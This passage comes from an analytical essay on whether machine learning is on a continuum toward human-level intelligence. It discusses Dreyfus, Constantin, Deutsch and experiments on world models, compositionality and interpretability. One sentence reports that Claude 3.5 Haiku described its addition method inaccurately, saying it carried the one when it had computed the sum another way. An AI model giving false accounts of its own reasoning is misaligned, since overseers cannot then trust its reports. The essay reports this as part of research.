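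The other analogy is Deutsch's, quoted in the blog post *Aeon Magazine* (2014). He says that people who hope to build an AGI before they understand how one works might as well expect a skyscraper to fly once it has enough floors. The skyscraper is a worse case than the tree because the monkey is at least moving in the right direction, while a building's height has nothing to do with whether it can fly.

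Both analogies depend on the missing premise. We already know where trees end and why buildings stay in place, but someone who compares machine learning to a tree still needs to show where its limit is.

Stuart's brother Hubert, the philosopher, did try to give one. His *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) divided intelligent activity into four types and argued that computers could handle only two. These were simple association, such as word-by-word translation with a mechanical dictionary, and simple formal problems, such as the game of nim, which a program can calculate out completely. The other two were complex formal problems, such as chess and Go, and the informal activities of everyday life, such as translating a sentence in context, guessing riddles or recognizing a distorted pattern. Dreyfus argued that the latter two require abilities that digital programs lack,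 including a tolerance for ambiguity and a sense of what is essential in a situation. He thought significant progress on them would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only existing prototype.

Sixty years later, Dreyfus's record is mixed. Deep Blue mastered chess by searching through enormous numbers of moves on fast hardware, which extended an approach whose limits he had thought were near. Digital computers can now also translate in context and recognize distorted patterns, so he was wrong about the hardware as well. But the programs that do these things are trained neural networks, not larger versions of the ones he criticized, in which programmers wrote out the rules, so researchers did have to switch to a different approach.

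Neural networks, the other tree, already existed when he wrote. Mitchell recalls that in 1958 the *New York Times* reported on the perceptron, an early neural network, as the embryo of a computer that the US Navy expected to walk, talk and be conscious. She attributes the later success of deep networks to huge data sets, fast parallel chips and innovations in training. The original idea was necessary for that success, but for fifty years it was not nearly enough. This history fits neither premise 3 nor the opposite view that scale alone is sufficient.

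### First steps

Hubert Dreyfus later called this mistake the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Mitchell quotes Dreyfus describing it as the belief that AI researchers have from the start been "inching along a continuum" that ends in AI, so that even a trivial improvement brings them closer. The mistake is to call an improvement a first step toward AI without already knowing that the path leads there.

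Mitchell's own version is the first of four fallacies she blames for overconfidence about AI, the belief that "narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence". Her examples are Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which people greeted as steps toward something much larger. She adds that common sense has always been the unexpected obstacle on this supposed continuum. She discusses the fallacy in only three short paragraphs, but elsewhere in the paper she gives a reason to distrust the continuum. Networks often learn shortcuts, which are statistical associations that give the right answers on the training data but fail on new cases. Still, she called it a matter of debate whether more layers and more data could produce understanding or whether something more fundamental was missing.

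GPT-3 is the weak example on Mitchell's list. Deep Blue could only play chess, and improving its chess would not have changed that. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, with no change to its parameters. Given three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, it would often supply the French, though OpenAI had not trained it specifically to do this. Learning a task from a handful of examples is part of what people mean by general intelligence, so GPT-3 seems to have been a step toward it. Mitchell's point holds better for programs that master a single game through millions of practice rounds, because people do underestimate how far that is from coping with a task for which little data exists.

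This shows that ability increased from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but not how far it can keep increasing. There may also be no single scale of intelligence. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) asks whether an agent that does very well on one problem is more intelligent than one that does fairly well on many. It also asks how to rank an AI system that handles complex problems better than simple ones, which would be odd in a person. Unless someone decides how much each dimension counts, "further along the continuum" has no definite meaning, and a system can improve on most dimensions without improving on the one that matters.

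The opposing view to Dreyfus and Mitchell's draws on an idea from physics. "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, argues that large changes in quantity can produce qualitatively new phenomena. One water molecule is not wet, for example, and a road that carries 10,000 cars in 15 minutes may take over an hour to carry 20,000. Some machine-learning researchers think their field works this way, and the history of machine translation supports them. Warren Weaver proposed statistical translation in 1949, but researchers soon abandoned the approach and raised theoretical objections to it. IBM published its first statistical translation model in 1988, using nearly three million sentences. Its developers concluded that the real obstacle had been weak computers and a shortage of machine-readable text, which means the earlier critics had mistaken a difference of degree for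 a difference in kind.

Something similar happened with deep learning. Simpler methods tend to beat it on small data sets, but it far outperforms them on large ones. A researcher who compared the methods in 1990 and extrapolated from the results would have wrongly predicted that the simpler methods would stay ahead.

These examples count against premise 3, but they also count against forecasting from trends. If growth in quantity keeps producing new kinds of behavior, then trends in AI regularly break, and anyone who extrapolates from that pattern should expect other extrapolations to fail. The researchers who make this argument acknowledge that they may have picked their examples selectively, and that empirical findings often hold surprisingly far beyond the range of the original observations. Still, premise 3 could be false and the second conclusion true. Current methods might lead to Hard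 AI, and its arrival might still look sudden compared with the trend.

### From ape to human

Human evolution is the only known case of something becoming a human mind, and scholars disagree about whether it produced a difference in kind. Charles Darwin held that human and animal minds differ in degree, not in kind, and most researchers who compare species have agreed with him. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) disagreed in *Darwin's mistake*, arguing that a "profound functional discontinuity" separates human minds from all others.

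Penn and colleagues locate the difference in kind between human and animal minds in the ability to grasp higher-order relations, or relations between relations. Young children can see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, though birds do not look like dogs. Penn and colleagues claim that other animals perceive relations between things but cannot reinterpret them in this abstract way.

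Much of the evidence comes from a matching task. An animal sees a sample of two identical objects, AA, and must choose BB over CD. If the sample is a pair of different objects, EF, it must choose GH over JJ. Apes and baboons have passed versions of this test, and even pigeons have passed one that uses larger arrays of objects. That looks like a grasp of sameness and difference, but Penn and colleagues point out a cheaper way to pass, which is to estimate how varied each display is and pick the one that matches. One measure of variety is entropy,

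*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the share of the display made up of items of type *i*. A display of 16 identical icons has an entropy of 0, and a display of 16 different icons has an entropy of 4. With only two icons, the values are 0 for a matching pair and 1 for a mismatched pair, which is a much smaller gap to notice.

An experiment by Fagot and colleagues in 2001 fits this account. Two baboons and two people learned the task with arrays of 16 icons. When the experimenters cut the sample to two icons, the people did about as well as before. The baboons still got the "same" trials right but fell to chance on the "different" trials. That failure would be expected from an animal that compares amounts of variety, but not from one with a concept of difference. The experiment had only four subjects, though other studies also found that pigeons and baboons do better with 16 items than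 with two. The method is useful well beyond baboons, because a small change to the task revealed that two species that had looked alike at 16 icons had been doing different things.

Even if Penn and colleagues are right about all this, it does not rule out a gradual process having produced the human mind, and they do not think it does. They write that there are "no unbridgeable gaps in evolution" and that explaining how evolution crossed this one is among the most important challenges for cognitive science. They also describe the discontinuity as a difference in the degree to which humans and other animals approximate a system that manipulates symbols. *A Formalization of Cognitive Continuity/Discontinuity, to Settle the Darwin’s-Mistake Debate* attributes two claims to Darwin. The first is that if animal and human minds were discontinuous, then mutation and natural selection did not produce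 the human mind, and the second is that they are in fact continuous. The argument about Hard AI relies on the same inference as the first claim. On this reading, Darwin accepted that inference but denied that human and animal minds differ in kind. Penn and colleagues reject the inference because they think the minds do differ in kind and that evolution still produced the human one.

The two sides may be closer than the title *Darwin's mistake* suggests. Penn (2011), in *why are we so odd*, quotes Darwin calling the difference between human and ape minds "enormous". Replying to commentators, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) concluded that their hypothesis is closer to Darwin's view than to those of many of their contemporaries.

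One of those commentaries, *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008), offers a simpler explanation of the gap: every closely related hominid is extinct. If the intermediate species had survived, the difference might look gradual. The commentary also calls it premature to attribute the whole difference to one trait. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, suggests that animals given the right earlier experiences might show more advanced relational thought, in which case part of the gap would come from upbringing.

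Deutsch draws a bolder conclusion from the same comparison in the Oxford Martin School essay. He argues that humans have the ability that matters and apes do not, so the information needed to produce it must be in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He therefore thinks it plausible that "just a single idea" stands between us and AGI, though it would have to be one of the best ideas ever.

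A reader's reply in the forum discussion *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* identifies the flaw. Suppose that human intelligence needs A, B, C and D, and that chimpanzees already have A, B and C. D may be small, but it is useless by itself, and nobody knows how to build a chimpanzee. A short stretch of DNA also doesn't have to encode an idea. A few genetic changes could make a brain grow for longer, and the human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. The step from ape to human would then be an example of a change in quantity producing a difference in kind. The comparison supports the view that a small change can have very large effects, which is a problem for anyone who expects smooth progress, but it doesn't show whether the small change was a new mechanism or more of an old one.

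### Redrawing the line

Defenders of AI have long objected to arguments from difference in kind. They complain that whenever a machine masters something people took as a sign of intelligence, critics decide it never was one. This is known as the AI effect, usually summarized by a quip credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. If critics draw the line between kinds just beyond whatever machines can now do, premise 2 will always be true and will never predict anything.

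Part of the effect may arise because people who learn how a program works find nothing in it that resembles their own experience of thinking, so it strikes them as mere computation. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, attacked this habit in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, his rebuttal of Dreyfus. He thought the most insidious error in discussions of AI was to settle questions about machines by introspection. Introspection is a poor guide here because being human does not feel like being a collection of neurons any more than it feels like being a computer.

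Deutsch dismisses the complaint as a rationalization for a field that had, in his view, made no progress in six decades. A better answer is that the early tests were bad and it was right to drop them. Chess looked like a good test because people who play it well can usually do many other things. Deep Blue could play chess without those other abilities, and nobody could have been sure this was possible before someone built such a machine. Mitchell makes a related point about language tests with names like "Reading Comprehension Dataset". By 2021, programs had exceeded human scores on several of them without being able to read in the ordinary sense, partly because the tests allowed shortcuts.

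It is fair to drop a test when a machine passes it but lacks the abilities the test was supposed to indicate. That happened with chess, but it is harder to say that it happened with conversation, because systems that can discuss whether salt suits a food can also write software and prove theorems. Mathematics, unlike chess, has no fixed board or finite list of moves. A critic who now says that none of this counts has to name the missing ability before a machine acquires it. Neville-Neil did this in 2016 with his example of the robot and the salt, which makes his column more useful than many later, more learned statements of the same view.

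In *What General Intelligence Requires* (July 2026), Subhomoy Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, lists 23 constraints that any general intelligence would have to satisfy, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. One is symbol grounding, the requirement that a system's symbols connect to something other than more symbols. Bakshi accepts that performance improves predictably with scale, but argues that gains on benchmarks are no evidence that a system meets the structural requirements, because the available benchmarks do not test for most of them. Bakshi also makes five predictions, each with a family of benchmarks and a result that would count against it. Specifying these results in advance makes it harder for a skeptic to change the standard for intelligence once machines meet it, which is the problem the AI effect describes.

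The limited point about benchmarks is sound, since the baboons also scored well. Bakshi's argument that neither a single advance in architecture nor scaling alone can produce AGI is weaker. It relies on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's idea that the terms of one science need not reduce to those of another. "Money", for example, has no definition in physics, because coins, banknotes and ledger entries share no physical property that distinguishes them from everything else. Bakshi infers that an advance at one level of description is not by itself progress at the others.

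This is true in the sense of "constitute" that Fodor's idea supports, since a fact about neurons is not the same thing as a fact about contracts. But one process can still cause progress at several levels at once. A child who grows up among other people learns to use words, keep promises and bargain over sweets without a separate breakthrough for each. Fodor's distinction between vocabularies does not settle whether training a network on human writing and then rewarding it for results could do something similar, because that depends on what training causes.

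Bakshi also has only one example, since humans are the only known general intelligence. The paper acknowledges this and tries to manage it by keeping only the constraints that any general intelligence would need. That is the right rule, but it is hard to apply without a second case. In 1965, for example, the brain was the only thing that could recognize a distorted letter, and Dreyfus concluded that a machine would need to be the same sort of computer as the brain.

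## Whether systems trained on data learn concepts

Sarah Constantin, a mathematician by training, made the clearest technical case for premise 2 in her essay *Strong AI Isn't Here Yet* (2017). She argued that deep learning systems have no concepts and that nobody knows how to give them any. The steps of her argument are explicit enough that later experiments bear directly on them.

### Percepts and concepts

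Constantin thinks human-level AI must be able to deduce things from general claims such as "all men are mortal", because people can. Propositional logic joins whole statements with "and", "or" and "not", so it can express "Socrates is mortal and Plato is mortal". Predicate logic adds "for all" and "there exists", so it can express claims about every man, including men nobody has met. Someone who has seen 999 mortal men can use probability to guess that the next one will be mortal too, but deducing from "all men are mortal" that Socrates is mortal requires predicate logic.

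Before a system can attach a probability to "all men are mortal", it needs a way to determine what counts as a man. She distinguishes percepts, which are clusters of data points that are similar by some measure, from concepts, which are types of object that still apply when the raw data change. Suppose a system's data are 64×64-pixel pictures, and it treats some region in the space of such pictures as "men". If someone upgrades the camera to 128×128 pixels, what ensures that the new collection of men matches the old one?

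A grayscale picture of 64×64 pixels is a list of 4,096 numbers, and one of 128×128 pixels is a list of 16,384. The usual distance between two pictures is the square root of the sum of squared differences between matching pixels. That distance is undefined for lists of different lengths, so none of the new, larger pictures can belong to the old cluster. A programmer could shrink them by averaging each 2×2 block of pixels, but only by already knowing how the two formats are related. Averaging would not help if the next piece of data about men were a sentence.

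Even within one format, distance is a poor guide to what a picture shows. Suppose a white picture has a single black column 64 pixels tall, with white counted as 0 and black as 1. Moving the column one pixel to the right changes 128 pixels, for a distance of √128, or about 11.3. Erasing the bottom half of the column changes 32 pixels, for a distance of about 5.7, so the picture with half the column missing counts as closer to the original than the picture with the whole column slightly moved.

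Constantin describes neural networks as simplified Bayesian probability models. In the full Bayesian version, each weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value, and new data update the distributions. Ordinary training keeps only the most likely values. Nobody knows how to use the full version to assign and update probabilities for predicate statements in a coherent, general way, so she infers that nobody knows how to do it with the simplified one. A network could therefore acquire concepts only "somehow under the hood", without its designers understanding how. She thought that getting AI "by accident" from very large networks was about as likely as getting a cure for cancer by accident from very large biological data sets.

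She concluded that if strong AI came within a hundred years or so, it would be because of a conceptual breakthrough. Her examples of major advances were neural networks and backpropagation, the method that works out how each weight affects the loss. She counted new network designs as minor advances, and thought strong AI was very unlikely without at least minor advances. A few months later, Google researchers published the transformer. Today's LLMs are built on it, though it was a minor advance by her standard.

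### What designers cannot specify

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that training will not find concepts because nobody can specify them. Nobody could write rules for recognizing a cat in a photograph either, but trained systems learned to do it. Constantin anticipated this example and argued that image recognition works because convolutional networks, then the standard design for vision, contain human knowledge about images, such as the fact that natural scenes are fairly smooth.

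Later research has weakened this answer. In *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google cut pictures into patches and fed them to a transformer, whose design contains much less knowledge about images than that of a convolutional network. The transformer did worse than convolutional networks after training on medium-sized data sets. After training on very large ones it matched or beat them, so data had replaced some of the knowledge that designers build into convolutional networks.

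The inference from Bayesian models to neural networks is also doubtful. Constantin concedes that a restricted model may be easier to work with than a general one. The label "probability model", like "applied statistics", also does not specify what the trained network computes. Each logic gate on a computer chip performs only an operation of propositional logic, such as "and" or "not", but a chip made of these gates can run a program that proves theorems containing "for all".

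Training keeps whatever lowers the loss, so "by accident" is misleading too. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether the review was favorable, although nobody had labeled the reviews for the network. An angry review continues differently from a happy one, so tracking the mood improves the predictions. This suggests an alternative to Constantin's view: training produces concepts only to the extent that they help with prediction.

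Constantin has since changed her mind, though not exactly about this. In her April 2023 essay *Why I Am Not An AI Doomer*, she still doubted that current research would give machines adequate models of the world, or goals that survive a change in how they represent it. Her example was a chess engine that learns the game in one format and cannot transfer its knowledge to another. One reader objected that engineers can connect a chess network to a vision network and have it play from pictures. Another replied that this makes two systems with code to translate between them, which is a fair defense of her point.

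In a later post, *Rethinking AI*, she withdrew the 2023 essay and wrote that the safe bet is that the industry will "sooner-or-later" create minds as fully intelligent as ours. She no longer doubted that machine learning was on track to acquire whatever makes human intelligence special. But her reasons were mostly about the industry. She had assumed that researchers with unorthodox ideas would not get funding, and had found that they do. This casts doubt on premise 4 more than premise 2, because the success of current methods brings in funding for the search for new ones. She remained skeptical that current models have real agency, or that a machine could master the physical world without interacting with it.

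### A board inside a network

Board games make a cleaner test than photographs of men because experimenters know exactly which concept to look for. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, used Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change color. The researchers trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, only to predict the next move in a game from the previous ones, treating each game as a sentence and each of the 60 possible moves as a word. They did not give it the rules or any information about a board.

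After training on 20 million randomly generated games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorized games cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the training data excluded every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

Li and colleagues then looked for a representation of the board inside the network by training probes. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some fact from a network's intermediate values, in this case whether a square is empty, black or white. A linear probe, which uses only weighted sums, was wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the roughly 27% error rate on an untrained network. A probe with an extra layer had an error rate of 1.7% at best, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

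A probe can find information that a network never uses. To check whether this network used the information, the researchers changed its internal numbers until the probe's output showed a different color for one disc, then let the computation continue. The new predictions fit the altered board, averaging 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when the original predictions were measured against the same board. The method worked even on boards that no legal game could produce.

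The linear probe had failed because it was trained to detect the wrong concept. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both sides, so the relevant fact about a disc is whether it belongs to the player whose turn it is. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained a linear probe to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty". It reached 99.6% accuracy, while a linear probe for black and white never got above 75%. Adding a vector to the network's internal numbers also changed the moves it predicted. The network had a simple concept that the first experimenters overlooked because people describe the board by color. Failing to find a human concept in a network is therefore weak evidence that the network has no concepts.

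*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the test to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. It reports up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board layout, and similar internal features across the models.

The network's representation of the board meets part of Constantin's definition of a concept. Different lists of moves can lead to the same position, and a probe can read that position from the network whichever list the network received. But all the games were in the same 60-word format, so the experiment didn't test anything like her change of camera.

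The network also does not always rely on the full board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of a game, it sometimes computes the legal moves before it has computed the whole position, and this happens more often toward the end. As the board fills up, any remaining empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so a shortcut may be enough.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks trained on Othello use the board when they learn something new. They assigned each position a random label of 0 or 1, trained the network a little further on 100 labeled examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to different lists of moves that led to the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.70, and an identical network with no Othello training scored 0.71. The trained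 network also tended to confuse different positions that had the same legal moves. In another test, networks that had to reconstruct the board often got it wrong but still got the set of legal moves right, which is what one would expect if training builds only as much of a concept as prediction requires.

However, in the same paper, Othello training raised the transformer's accuracy from 75% to 96% when the task was to say whether black or white had more discs. Its knowledge of the board was incomplete, but a good deal of it carried over to this new task.

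### Orbits with and without gravity

Brenden Lake and colleagues had argued for this kind of test in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017). They contrasted recognizing patterns with building models of the world, which people can use for new goals. Someone who has learned the video game Frostbite can immediately play for the lowest score instead of the highest, or try to finish each level at the last moment. A system that has learned only which button tends to raise the score would need more training for either goal.

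Vafa and colleagues applied the idea to planets. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet,

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Kepler's ellipses predict where a planet will be, but Newton's law also applies to falling apples and tides.

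The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on positions from 10 million simulated solar systems. The model predicted planets' positions with an *R*² above 0.9999. (*R*² is the share of the variation in a quantity that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect.) They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, using the true force at 1% of the points, but the results were poor.

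In a larger test, the researchers trained the network on force strengths from thousands of systems, then used a program to search for the formula that best fit the network's predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of predictions. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)), and three of the five did not include distance. When the program was given predictions from a simple method with access to the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law all five times.

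The larger test was rather unfair, because a planet's path around a much heavier star does not depend on the planet's own mass, so nobody could work out the force from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two force readings from each test system in the training data. The network also failed the test on our solar system, which avoids this problem because they rescaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1.

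They also ran a small test of three LLMs that were among the best in mid-2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, each model received 450 positions and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. The instructions did not mention that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor. Models like these can recite Newton's law, but they did not apply it to the unlabeled numbers, and many physics students might not have either.

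Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the original failure to the network's design. The first problem was that it received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with nothing to indicate that symbol 3,500 is next to symbol 3,501. It had learned their order only roughly, with an *R*² of 0.86, and without accurate positions it could not compute distances. In experiments on simpler data, Liu and colleagues found that the error in this internal map followed the formula

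1 − *R*² ≈ 0.52 × *D*^(−1.15) × *V*^(1.33),

where *D* is the amount of training data and *V* is the number of symbols. Doubling the data cuts the error by about 55%, while doubling the number of symbols makes it 2.5 times as large. But with 7,000 symbols, the gains slowed markedly as the data grew toward 100 million symbols, and making the network's internal representation of each symbol larger hardly helped. Feeding in the coordinates as ordinary numbers removed the problem altogether.

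Even then, the network did not learn Newton's forces. What mattered was how many past positions it could see. Under Newton's laws, a planet's next position depends on its last two:

**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) + **a** Δ*t*².

Here **r** is the position, Δ*t* is a short interval and **a** is the acceleration, which points toward the sun and weakens with the square of the distance. A network given only two positions needs something equivalent to **a**, and therefore to the force, whereas a network given 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

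Liu and colleagues confirmed this with probes. With two positions, they could read the force from the network with an *R*² of about 0.999, but the dimensions of the ellipse with an *R*² of only about 0.9. With 100 positions, the *R*² was about 0.998 for the ellipse and about 0.9 for the force.

Liu and colleagues call the first network a physicist and the second a curve-fitter, but Kepler's ellipse, which the second network used, is also a concept. It was the better concept for this task, because the network that used it made more accurate predictions. Newton's law is better for many other tasks, but the training included none of them. Constantin could fairly point out that the first network learned Newton's concept only after people who already understood the physics had restricted the information it could use. However, the restriction was a single setting in a standard transformer, a much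 smaller change than the breakthrough she had in mind.

### Recombining the parts

Someone who has a concept can also combine it with others. Fodor and Pylyshyn based their best-known argument against neural networks on this ability in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, a property they called systematicity. If thoughts are structures built from symbols, systematicity is easy to explain, because both thoughts have the same parts and follow the same rule of combination. But an engineer could build a neural network that handles only one of these thoughts as easily as one that handles both. So if a network handles both, the fact that it is a network does not explain why. If the engineer designs the network to guarantee that it handles both, Fodor and Pylyshyn would say that this merely builds a symbol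 system out of artificial neurons.

This is an argument about explanation, so a network that behaved systematically would not refute it. But whether networks do behave systematically can be tested, and Lake and Marco Baroni tested it in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). Their data set, SCAN, has about 20,000 commands, such as "walk twice", each paired with the right sequence of actions. After training on a random selection, a network carried out 99.8% of the remaining commands correctly. Lake and Baroni then changed the selection so that "jump" appeared only by itself, while other verbs appeared in many combinations. A child who learns a new verb does not need separate lessons on doing it twice, but the best network carried out only 1.2% of new commands such as "jump twice" correctly.

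*Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) treats SCAN as the start of systematic testing in this area. Many later attempts to fix the problem changed the network's architecture, but Lake and Baroni changed the training in *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-Learning Neural Network* (2023). They trained a standard transformer on a long series of small invented languages. In each one, it had to work out the meanings of new words from a few examples and then combine the words. In a test with made-up words, 25 people gave the expected answer 80.7% of the time. The network did about as well and made similar mistakes, while GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, did so at most 58% of the time.

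The new training also almost eliminated errors on SCAN's "jump" test. But on commands that required longer sequences of actions than any in training, the network failed every time. It had learned to combine words in the ways it had practiced, which is less than Fodor and Pylyshyn meant by systematicity. Still, the network had no built-in symbols, so practice can explain at least some of what they thought only a symbolic architecture could explain.

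Florian Redhardt, Yassir Akram and Simon Schug found in *Scaling Can Lead to Compositional Generalization* (2025) that ordinary networks also learn to handle new combinations as their size and training data grow, as long as the data cover the range of possible combinations well enough. The designers of SCAN's "jump" test deliberately removed that coverage. An LLM's training data contain almost every common verb in thousands of combinations, which is probably why chatbots seldom make the mistake that the SCAN network did.

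Researchers can also look for this structure inside a network. A homomorphism is a mapping that preserves the way things combine. If a network has one, it builds its internal state for "jump twice" from "jump" and "twice" using the same operation that builds "walk twice" from "walk" and "twice". *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* measures how far a network departs from this rule and reports that the measure predicts how well the network handles new combinations.

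### Concepts inside language models

For an LLM, switching from English to Greek changes the raw data much as Constantin's change of camera does, and switching from text to pictures changes it more drastically. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic broke down the internal activity of the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet into millions of features, each active only for certain inputs. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, even though the researchers had used only text to find the features. When they set the feature's activity to ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

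This feature looks like a concept by Constantin's definition. It cannot be a cluster of similar raw data, because a Greek sentence and a photograph share no letters or pixels. It appeared in a network trained by gradient descent, without anyone having specified it.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, found that a later model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, can use such features in sequence. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then answered Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered Sacramento. When asked for the opposite of "small", it used many of the same features for smallness and for opposites in English, French and Chinese, along with some specific to each language. The proportion of features shared between languages was more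 than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model. This suggests that larger models rely more on concepts independent of language, though the comparison covers only two models.

Other abilities relied more on a mix of partial methods. To add 36 and 59, Haiku estimated the total in one part of the network and worked out the last digit in another. When asked how it got the answer, it instead described carrying the one, as taught in schools. Vafa and colleagues cite similar work by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues (2024), who found that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", meaning many narrow rules that each cover some of the cases. Lindsey and colleagues' methods for studying Haiku gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

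None of this shows that a network represents "all men" in addition to "man", which is the other half of what Constantin asked for. Current systems prove theorems that contain "for all", but they write their deductions step by step, so the logic may be partly in the text instead of in the network. This may not matter much for her argument about what machines can do, since people also need paper for long proofs.

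Premise 2 fails as Constantin stated it, because training on data does produce some concepts that survive a change of format. Premise 3 is harder to judge, because whether a failure shrinks with scale depends on its cause. If the training data cover a concept's uses but the network is too small or has seen too few examples, more of both should help, as it did with new combinations of familiar parts. If a different concept predicts the data equally well or better, more of the same data does not favor the intended one. Training on far more orbits, for example, would probably have made the network better at predicting ellipses, but to get it to learn gravity, the researchers had to change either its input or its training task.

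## Whether machine learning can create new explanations

The networks that learned Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force both arrived at ideas that people already had. David Deutsch, the physicist who compared AGI research to adding floors to a skyscraper until it flies, thinks the ability that matters is creating explanations nobody had before. He argues that machine learning lacks this ability and is not on the way to acquiring it. But in 2026 AI systems proved some of the best-known open conjectures in mathematics, which is a good deal of evidence against his argument.

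### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch developed his view in the book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), in the essay *Creative Blocks* (2012) and in Deutsch's *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, a chapter in the collection *Possible Minds* (2019). The steps are roughly these:

- People are universal explainers. Given enough time and memory, they can create and understand any explanation that any thinking being could.
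- They create explanations by guessing and then criticizing their guesses. Data can test a guess but cannot produce one.
- Statistical learning adjusts or chooses among guesses that it already has.
- A program trained to meet a fixed objective cannot do the guessing, because a thinker must be free to change the objective.
- AGI therefore needs a breakthrough in philosophy, an understanding of how people create explanations.

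Clifford Siskin hosted a talk by Deutsch in Cambridge. Siskin's summary, *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, gives the conclusion as "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI." This is premise 2, with "kind" understood in terms of universality.

*The Beginning of Infinity* defines a good explanation as one that is hard to vary while still accounting for what it is meant to explain. One of Deutsch's examples of a bad explanation is the Greek myth that winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter is in the underworld. A storyteller could change the grief to anger, or swap in another goddess, and the myth would account for winter just as well. The modern explanation, the tilt of the Earth's axis, is harder to change without getting the seasons wrong, and it also implies that Australia has its summer in January.

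### Whether people are universal

Deutsch argues from the theory of computation that people can understand anything. Any computer with a universal set of basic operations can carry out any computation that another computer can. He infers that human brains can think whatever an AGI could, subject only to limits of speed and memory, which technology can remove.

The theorem is sound, but Deutsch's conclusion doesn't follow from it. A person with enough time and paper could work through an LLM's calculations by hand, and might understand no more of the result than the man in Searle's Chinese room. A laptop is also universal in the same sense as a person. Deutsch would agree that whatever sets people apart must therefore be in the program they run, but the theorem doesn't show which programs have it.

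Deutsch argues that for hundreds of thousands of years our ancestors could think but used the ability almost entirely to copy one another, so that in a typical generation nobody invented anything. Someone who lived among them and counted inventions would have wrongly concluded that they could not invent. If Deutsch is right, a shortage of original theories from AI systems is weak evidence that they cannot produce them.

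*The Beginning of Infinity* also has a chapter on how systems become universal, which is in tension with Deutsch's conclusion about AI. Early scripts had signs for whole words. Scribes added signs for sounds, for limited purposes such as writing names, until a small set of signs could spell any word in the language, including words nobody had coined yet. Deutsch argues that gradual improvement can end in a sudden jump to universality. But each improvement also brought universality closer, even though no scribe was aiming at it.

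### Guesses and updates

Deutsch's case against statistics is clearest in what he wrote about Bayesian updating, the rule for revising the probability of a hypothesis *h* after seeing evidence *e*:

P(*h* | *e*) = P(*e* | *h*) × P(*h*) / P(*e*).

He holds that updating can fine-tune or choose among existing guesses about why someone is doing something, but cannot supply a new one. His example is an early human who watches another cut a groove in some wood and gather dry kindling. Suppose the watcher has thought of two purposes, making a bowl (probability 0.6) and making an ornament (0.4). Neither gives much reason to gather kindling, so let the probability of gathering it be 0.02 for a bowl and 0.01 for an ornament. The updated probability of a bowl is 0.012 / (0.012 + 0.004), or 0.75. The watcher is now more confident of a wrong answer. The other man is making a fire, but the watcher had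 not thought of that hypothesis, so its probability started at zero and no evidence can raise it.

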